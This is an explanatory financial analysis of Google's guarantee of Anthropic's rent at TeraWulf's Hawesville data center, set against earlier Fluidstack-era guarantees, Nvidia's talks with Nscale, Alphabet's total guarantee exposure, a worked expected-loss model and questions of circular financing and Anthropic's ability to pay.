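If Google had rented the site and sublet it to Anthropic, it could have required Anthropic to use TPUs and planned to take the halls back later. It could also have charged Anthropic more rent than it paid TeraWulf. A 5% markup on the average rent would bring in $47.5 million a year, slightly less than a 1% guarantee fee on $5.25 billion, but Google would have had to hold the lease for 20 years.

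Anthropic would probably also have objected to a sublease, which would have made a competitor its landlord when it is trying to manage more of its own computing. Under the guarantee, Google gets a right to the halls only if Anthropic defaults.

Google might have earned more by lending TeraWulf the money. If it borrowed $5.25 billion at 5% and lent it at 7.75%, it would make about $144 million a year, nearly three times the $52.5 million from a 1% fee. But it would carry the construction risk, which the guarantee leaves to TeraWulf and its bondholders, and it would depend on TeraWulf refinancing the debt in 2031. Since bond investors were prepared to consider those risks, Google had little reason to tie up its own cash.

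Buying more Anthropic shares would have done the least for the Hawesville data center. An extra $5 billion would have bought about 60 million shares at the listing price, or roughly 0.5% of the company. Anthropic already had plenty of cash, but lenders were worried that it lacked an investment-grade rating. Google's purchase wouldn't have helped them unless Anthropic had set the money aside for them.

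Google uses other methods elsewhere. It has a minority stake in Crux AI, a computing venture with Blackstone, according to Sean. Suresh (2026) reported in *Google Expands Financing Efforts To Boost AI Chip Sales* that in March 2026 Google was also considering investing about $100 million in a cloud computing company. The guarantee suited Hawesville because the project already had a developer, site and tenant, and mainly lacked a stronger credit rating behind the rent.

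### The earlier guarantees and Fluidstack

Google had guaranteed leases several times before Hawesville, usually with Fluidstack as the tenant. In many of these deals Fluidstack leases and operates the data center, fills it with TPUs, and rents the computing power to Anthropic, according to Longport.

At Lake Mariner, Google backed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and received warrants for about 41 million TeraWulf shares, roughly 8% of the company, TheFly reported. Fluidstack then leased a third building with another 160 MW. Google added $1.4 billion of backing and received warrants for 32.5 million more shares, according to TheFly. This brought Google's total backing to $3.2 billion and its potential stake in TeraWulf to about 14%, TeraWulf (2025) announced.

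| Site | Developer | Google's backing | Warrants for Google | Is it an Anthropic site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | $1.8 billion, raised to $3.2 billion | About 14% of TeraWulf | Yes, according to press reports |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | $1.4 billion | About 5.4% of Cipher | Yes, according to press reports |
| Abernathy, Texas | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | $1.3 billion | Apparently none | Probably; Epoch AI lists it as one |
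| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | Amount unclear | Unclear | Yes, according to press reports |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | Anthropic's rent; any cap is unknown | None; Google charges a fee | Yes, Anthropic signed the lease |

Alphabet does not name the developers or tenants it supports, so outsiders have had to work out who uses each site. The Next Web's *Google is using Nvidia’s own playbook*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Lake Mariner will house thousands of TPUs for Anthropic. It also describes River Bend and a computing lease in Colorado City, Texas, as Anthropic projects. The Texas lease is almost certainly Barber Lake, because the location and $1.4 billion guarantee match.

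Anthropic's use of the Abernathy site is less certain. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) describes the user of the site's 168 MW only as a "global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". That could be Anthropic or one of several other companies. Epoch AI's list of sites for Anthropic's TPUs is better evidence.

The lack of any public mention of Google's TPUs at Hawesville is very weak evidence about which chips the site will hold. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) described Lake Mariner as a place for Fluidstack to install graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells. The law firm may have used the term loosely for any AI chip, but someone reading the notice in August 2025 would not have guessed that Lake Mariner would hold TPUs.

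Google was already taking a risk on Anthropic in these deals. Fluidstack needs Anthropic's payments to cover its own rent, and could soon default if they stopped. Longport, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Alphabet's executives therefore consider the risk that the final customer will default or go bankrupt. Google could also have to pay if Fluidstack defaulted because it ran its own business badly.

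### What changed at Hawesville

Anthropic rents the Hawesville site directly, so Google no longer faces the separate risk that Fluidstack fails. Anthropic also avoids paying Fluidstack a margin on the rent. But Google loses a partner that has been putting TPUs into the buildings, so it matters more whether Anthropic has privately promised Google anything about the chips.

TeraWulf left its joint venture with Fluidstack when it announced the Anthropic lease in July, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026).

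Google may have backed Anthropic directly at another site before Hawesville. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reported in July that Google would guarantee Anthropic's leases from Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer. Banks led by Morgan Stanley would lend Nexus $15 billion. If that deal went ahead, the move toward direct leases began before November.

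The change from warrants to a fee is harder to explain. The reasons below are inferences from the terms and from TeraWulf's finances.

More warrants at the Lake Mariner rate could have raised Google's total potential stake in TeraWulf to roughly 30% to 40%. In both Lake Mariner deals, Google received warrants for about 23 million TeraWulf shares per $1 billion guaranteed. At that rate, a $5.25 billion guarantee would have brought it warrants for about 120 million more shares, and a $9 billion guarantee about 207 million. The companies could have agreed on a lower rate, but TeraWulf's other shareholders would still have given up a lot. Google may not have wanted such a large stake either, because under American accounting rules a company that owns 20% or more of another normally has to report its share of the other's profits and losses.

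Google backed ten-year leases at Lake Mariner, but its guarantee at Hawesville may last less than a year if Anthropic gets its rating when TeraWulf expects. It would be strange for TeraWulf to give Google a permanent share of the company for such short support. A fee can last as long as the guarantee does, even if Anthropic's rating takes longer than expected.

**Shares are an unreliable way to compensate Google for this risk.** TeraWulf sold stock at $19 a share in April 2026, but the price was $11.70 on the day it announced Google's guarantee, according to 智东西. At those prices, the 73.5 million shares covered by Google's existing warrants were worth about $1.4 billion and $860 million, before any cost of exercising the warrants. A slump in AI could push the price down further and make it harder for Anthropic to pay its rent. If Anthropic didn't pay, Google would have to make payments just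 as its compensation lost value.

**TeraWulf and Anthropic can now pay Google in cash.** In August 2025 TeraWulf was still mainly a bitcoin miner, and paying Google in warrants let it keep its cash for construction. By late 2026 it had much more lease income. Anthropic is also a party to the Hawesville agreements and has far more cash than TeraWulf, so it can pay part of the fee directly.

The guarantee's short duration is probably the best of these explanations, because it accounts for a fee even if TeraWulf would have been willing to issue more shares. Google apparently received no new warrants at Abernathy, which complicates this account slightly because it suggests that Google had stopped asking for shares in every deal by October 2025, long before Anthropic became a direct tenant. Google might have decided that its existing TeraWulf warrants were enough, since they would gain value if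 Abernathy helped TeraWulf grow.

### Nvidia considers a guarantee for another Anthropic site

In October 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee for a West Virginia data center that Anthropic plans to use. The developer is Nscale, a British AI cloud company in which Nvidia already owns shares. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* first reported the talks. The companies had not signed a deal, and the terms could still change.

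The site is similar in size to Hawesville, at 460 MW, and *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商* (龙) puts the likely guarantee at more than $5 billion. Unlike Google, Nvidia would guarantee the building's residual value. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reports that if Nscale fell behind on its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take charge of the campus and help to sell and re-let it.

Nvidia would take on risk during construction, whereas Google's guarantee at Hawesville starts only when each building is complete. Nvidia's backing would reportedly allow Nscale to borrow at an investment-grade rating. Because Google waits, TeraWulf gives up that advantage and is selling high-yield bonds.

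Nscale may need the earlier support more. When it filed to go public, it had not yet raised the money to build or equip the site, and Anthropic can withdraw if the financing isn't ready by a set deadline, Dina reports. Nscale would then lose a $45 billion contract, which makes up more than 40% of its contracted future revenue. That contract covers computing as well as space, so it isn't directly comparable with the $19 billion of rent at Hawesville.

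The talks suggest that guarantees have become a normal way for chip suppliers to compete for Anthropic's business. The Next Web describes Google as copying tactics that Nvidia had already used to increase demand for its own chips. Nvidia now has a reason to respond, because data centers with Google's backing have been borrowing at 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for those built around Nvidia's chips, according to Channel Insider's *Google Anchors $200 Billion AI Financing Push for Anthropic’s TPU Buildout*.

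Nscale plans to fill the West Virginia building with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so Nvidia also knows what it would be supporting. Nobody has announced a similar plan for Google's chips at Hawesville.

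## What Google stands to lose

Google had guaranteed the rent on many other data centers before it signed for Hawesville. At the end of September 2026, those guarantees could have cost its parent company, Alphabet, up to $48.0 billion, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025. Sean takes both figures from Alphabet's quarterly report. Alphabet had also agreed to provide another $27.7 billion in guarantees that it had not yet signed, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone.

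### What the $48 billion means

The $48.0 billion is the notional amount, the most Alphabet could have to pay. Its balance sheet shows only the estimated cost, or fair value. At the end of June, the fair value was $815 million and the notional amount was $43.8 billion, according to Alphabet (2026).

Alphabet would lose the whole notional amount only if every tenant defaulted before paying any more rent and the empty halls were worthless. The maximum shrinks as tenants pay, and it excludes any cash or shares Alphabet might receive when it pays to end a guarantee. 张 reports that Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights sees no need to worry too much about the total for now, because several things reduce the likely loss.

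The fair value has been rising faster than the maximum. It rose from $69 million at the end of 2025, or 0.4% of the maximum, to $815 million six months later, or 1.9%. Alphabet charged $77 million of that increase against its profit. The other $669 million presumably came with new guarantees, which added about $26.8 billion to the maximum. If so, Alphabet valued the new guarantees at about 2.5% of what they could cost, about six times the ratio for the older ones. At 2.5%, a Hawesville guarantee with a maximum of $5.25 billion to $9 billion would appear as a liability of about $130 million to $225 million.

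The worst case can be severe even when the average loss is small. David Gonzales and Alastair Drake of Moody's made this point about the big cloud companies' lease commitments in general, writing that "the accounting liability is unlikely to reflect certain plausible future scenarios" (quoted in The Next Web's *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, 2026).

The $48.0 billion can't include Hawesville, because Google signed that guarantee on 4 November. The $27.7 billion might include it, because TeraWulf had expected support from an investment-grade company since July, so Google may have agreed to the main terms by September. Excluding the part for Crux AI, Alphabet had promised $17.7 billion, which is more than either guess at Hawesville's maximum. But Alphabet does not name the sites, so the whole sum could be for other projects.

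Alphabet's next annual report should include Hawesville in its total of signed guarantees, even though TeraWulf won't have finished any of the buildings, because the total already includes guarantees for unfinished sites. According to 张, the guarantees on about ten projects had not yet taken effect in July because the developers were still building.

### What Google gets after a default

According to Sean's account of the September report, if a tenant stops paying, Alphabet covers the rent, and in some deals the power bill, and then takes over the halls or sublets them. In the June report, Alphabet says it has the right, but no obligation, to take over a lease. It can also end a guarantee with a single payment, under certain conditions or after a set period.

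At Hawesville this payment is the termination fee, and paying it would give Google a right to the equity of Raylan Data, the landlord. Nobody has published the amount. If the fee were about $5.25 billion, enough to repay the bonds, Google could end up owning a finished campus for $0.75 billion to $1.25 billion more than TeraWulf's November estimate of the building cost.

Google accepted harsher terms at River Bend, Hut 8's site in Louisiana. The rating agency Fitch says that Google would owe every payment on the 15-year lease if Fluidstack defaulted, and that neither side can withdraw even if construction runs very late. The lease is worth $7 billion, plus about $2 billion for costs such as power, property tax and insurance. Hut 8 gave Google no warrants. People familiar with the deal called it an exception that Google is unlikely to repeat, according to 张.

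The value of the halls would depend a lot on why Anthropic had failed. If its customers had moved to Gemini, or a lawsuit had ruined it, while the rest of the AI business kept growing, Google would probably want the space. In July 2026 Google was short of cloud capacity and was adding it from other companies at a higher cost than its own, which S&P Global (2026) reported as a drag on Google's profit margin. It had also signed a short-term lease in June that committed it to about $5.8 billion. In a market like that, 401 MW with a working grid connection could be worth more than the rent, and Google might lose nothing.

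Google might still have to fill the halls with computers. Anthropic leases much of its equipment, so the owners could remove it. Replacing the computers would cost about $10 billion at the price TeraWulf expects Anthropic to pay. If the racks held TPUs, Google could try to lease them and keep them running, but it would have less use for another company's chips.

In a slump, Google would have empty space of its own. At the end of September, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly halls and servers it was still building or installing. Google would also have to start paying rent on leases it had signed for itself. Alphabet warns investors that if its partners fail or the industry runs into trouble, it may "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Subletting would be difficult too, because other landlords and guarantors would be looking for tenants at the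 same time.

American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company keep the leases it wants and reject the others, so Google would tend to get the sites that Anthropic found least useful or most overpriced. Anthropic would be more likely to reject Hawesville if rents elsewhere had fallen well below what it agreed to pay in 2026.

### A worked example of the expected loss

Google's expected loss is the chance that Anthropic defaults while the guarantee is in force, multiplied by the unpaid rent minus the value of the halls. Google and Anthropic have not published estimates of these numbers. The example below assumes that:

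- Anthropic owes $950 million at the end of each year for 20 years, and any default comes just after a payment.
- Google must cover all the later rent, with no cap.
- Future payments lose 5% of their value for each year of waiting.
- The halls are worth 90% of the unpaid rent to Google when AI demand is strong, and 40% when it is weak.

If Anthropic defaulted after one year, it would leave about $18 billion of rent unpaid, worth $10.9 billion at the start of the lease. If the chance of such a default is 2%, the expected unpaid rent is $219 million. Google would lose 10% of the unpaid rent if demand were strong and 60% if it were weak.

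| Guarantee | Assumed chance of default | Expected unpaid rent | Google's expected loss, strong demand | Google's expected loss, weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after one year | 2% | $219 million | $22 million | $131 million |
| Never ends | 2% a year | $1.7 billion | $168 million | $1.0 billion |
| Never ends, weaker tenant | 4% a year | $3.0 billion | $304 million | $1.8 billion |

With the same yearly chance of default, a guarantee that never ends costs Google about eight times as much as one that ends after a year. It doesn't cost 20 times as much, because later defaults leave less rent unpaid.

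The last row is probably the more realistic one for a guarantee that lasts the full 20 years. Google is released once Anthropic has held a strong credit rating for long enough, so the guarantee would last that long only if Anthropic never did. A company like that is more likely to default than one that gets its rating on schedule, so Google can't treat the length of the guarantee and the chance of default as separate risks.

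If Google charged a fee of 1% a year on $5.25 billion, which is only a guess, it would receive $52.5 million in the first year. That is more than the expected loss on a one-year guarantee if demand is strong, but well below the expected loss if demand is weak. Over 20 years, the fee would be worth about $560 million at the start of the lease, allowing for a 2% chance each year that a default ends the payments. That would cover the expected loss if demand is strong, and about half of the expected loss if demand is weak.

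The results also depend on the exit terms. If Google could always end its obligation for $5.25 billion, the $131 million in the first row would fall to about $100 million. It would fall further if the campus Google received in return had any value.

Market prices suggest that 2% is not an especially cautious assumption. On 29 October, insurance against a default by Alphabet itself cost as much as 0.84% of the insured debt a year, according to 信報財經新聞's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*. If insurers expected lenders to recover 40% after a default, that price would imply a default chance of about 1.4% a year. The real chance is surely much lower, since insurers also charge for uncertainty, and Alphabet's shares had just fallen by as much as 13.7% in a day. Even so, a 1% fee for backing Anthropic would be only slightly more than investors were charging to back Alphabet, a far safer company.

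### Why the losses would come together

Anthropic is most likely to fail when AI demand is weak, which is also when the halls would be worth least. Google's potential loss therefore grows as Anthropic becomes more likely to default, which finance specialists call wrong-way risk. The example doesn't account for this, because it treats the strength of AI demand as unrelated to what happens to Anthropic.

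Google's expected loss can more than double if Anthropic is more likely to fail when demand is weak. Suppose demand is weak in one year out of five. If Anthropic's chance of failing did not depend on demand, Google would lose an average of 20% of the unpaid rent after a default, and its expected loss on a one-year guarantee would be $44 million. If three out of four failures happened in years of weak demand, the average loss would be 47.5% and the expected loss $104 million.

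Google's other interests in Anthropic are much larger than the guarantee at Hawesville.

| Google's interest in Anthropic | Amount | What happens if Anthropic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $147 billion at the listing price | Most of the value disappears |
| Minimum cloud payments | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Google loses much of what Anthropic has not yet paid, but can resell the computing |
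| Guarantees at four earlier sites | About $12.9 billion | Google may have to cover Fluidstack's rent |
| Guarantee at Hawesville | Perhaps $5.25 billion to $9 billion | Google pays rent or a termination fee, if the guarantee is in force |

Google's backing at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake, Abernathy and River Bend totals $12.9 billion. One failure could trigger those guarantees and the one at Hawesville, for a total of about $18 billion to $22 billion. The total would be higher if Google has also guaranteed Anthropic's leases from the Texas developer Nexus, as MediaPost reported it would.

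Google would lose by far the most on its shares in Anthropic. At the end of June, Alphabet valued its holdings in private companies at about $124 billion, not counting companies over which it has significant influence. Most of this was in one unnamed company that is almost certainly Anthropic. If Anthropic's value collapsed, Alphabet would report much of that sum as a loss.

Google Cloud would also suffer, but it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Its revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, Xinhua reports. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $4.1 billion a quarter, or 13% of that.

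Google loses no cash when Anthropic's share price falls, and it has invested only about $33 billion in the company, far less than its stake is worth. The Hawesville guarantee adds little to Google's total risk on Anthropic, but if Anthropic failed to pay its rent, Google would have to pay cash at a bad time.

Alphabet could cover the $9 billion, which is less than 4% of the $242.5 billion it had in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June. Anubhav Arora, an analyst at Fitch, argues that Google still has a strong ability to raise funds. He points to the more than $185 billion its operations generated in twelve months, and says Fitch relies heavily on Google's guarantees when it rates these projects investment grade, according to 张.

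Alphabet's spending plans leave it less room than that suggests. It would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 capital spending target, according to Rijo. If its operations brought in about as much cash as in the third quarter, that cash would fall roughly $20 billion to $30 billion short of the spending. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told 信報財經新聞 that Alphabet's shareholders could gain a great deal if its AI investments succeed, while its bondholders would bear losses if those investments go badly.

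Alphabet's guarantees could all come due in the same downturn. They now include buying back AI chip systems from customers in some circumstances, so Google might have to cover rent, take back chips and fill its own new data centers at once.

### Is the financing circular?

Critics call the arrangement circular finance because money moves in both directions between Google and Anthropic. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud computing. Google also guarantees rent that Anthropic owes to other companies. If Google's money and credit let Anthropic buy more computing than it otherwise could, Google's sales may overstate independent demand.

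The Next Web reports that Google's guarantee makes a developer's debt cheaper, the project buys Google's TPU chips, and Anthropic rents them. It mainly objects that the guarantees move risk off Google's balance sheet. It does not accuse Google of inventing demand, and it finds nothing improper, since Alphabet discloses the sums.

The charge fits Crux AI better than Hawesville because Google owns part of Crux AI and has promised it $10.0 billion of guarantees. Google also counts a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI in its $567.7 billion backlog of future revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That contract is only 3% of the backlog, while Anthropic's minimum payments would be about a fifth if Google counts them in full, so the backlog depends much more on whether Anthropic can pay than on the Crux AI contract.

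Anthropic pays its Hawesville rent to TeraWulf, not Google, but the financing could still make demand look stronger than it is. If lenders focus more on Google's credit than on Anthropic's business, Anthropic can rent space that its customers may never need.

The argument that the financing is circular is weaker if most of Anthropic's money comes from customers and unrelated investors. In its securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is $68 billion a year at the same pace, about twice what Google has invested in it. Anthropic's listing in November raised about $81 billion from the public. Google's money has helped Anthropic grow, but it can't explain most of the demand for Claude.

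### Can Anthropic pay?

The average annual rent at Hawesville is about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, or roughly five days of sales. The $81 billion from the listing would cover all 20 years of rent four times over. Anthropic could easily afford this lease if it had no others.

But Anthropic also has about $895 billion of future computing and infrastructure commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the same pace. The payments due in the first twelve months would use up a year's revenue, leaving nothing for staff or other bills. Cash from share sales can cover the difference for a while, but Anthropic may have spent much of it by the time Google's guarantee takes effect, in late 2027 at the earliest.

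Whether Anthropic can meet these commitments depends mainly on how fast it grows. If they fell due evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, though some run for much longer and the payments will be uneven. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic would be more than $20 billion short every year before other costs. The roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from the listing and the private share sale would cover that shortfall for about five years at most. If revenue doubled, Anthropic would have about $46 billion a year left for other costs.

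Anthropic would have good reason to keep paying for Hawesville even if money were tight. Rent is only about 30% of the estimated $3.2 billion a year that the site will cost to run, including the computers. Once Anthropic has installed them, it would lose the income they earn if it stopped paying rent, so it would probably cut spending on new capacity first. Google is therefore unlikely to face a default at Hawesville alone. It would more likely have to pay because Anthropic as a whole was failing, which would also put Google's shares in Anthropic, its cloud contract with the company and the other guarantees at risk.
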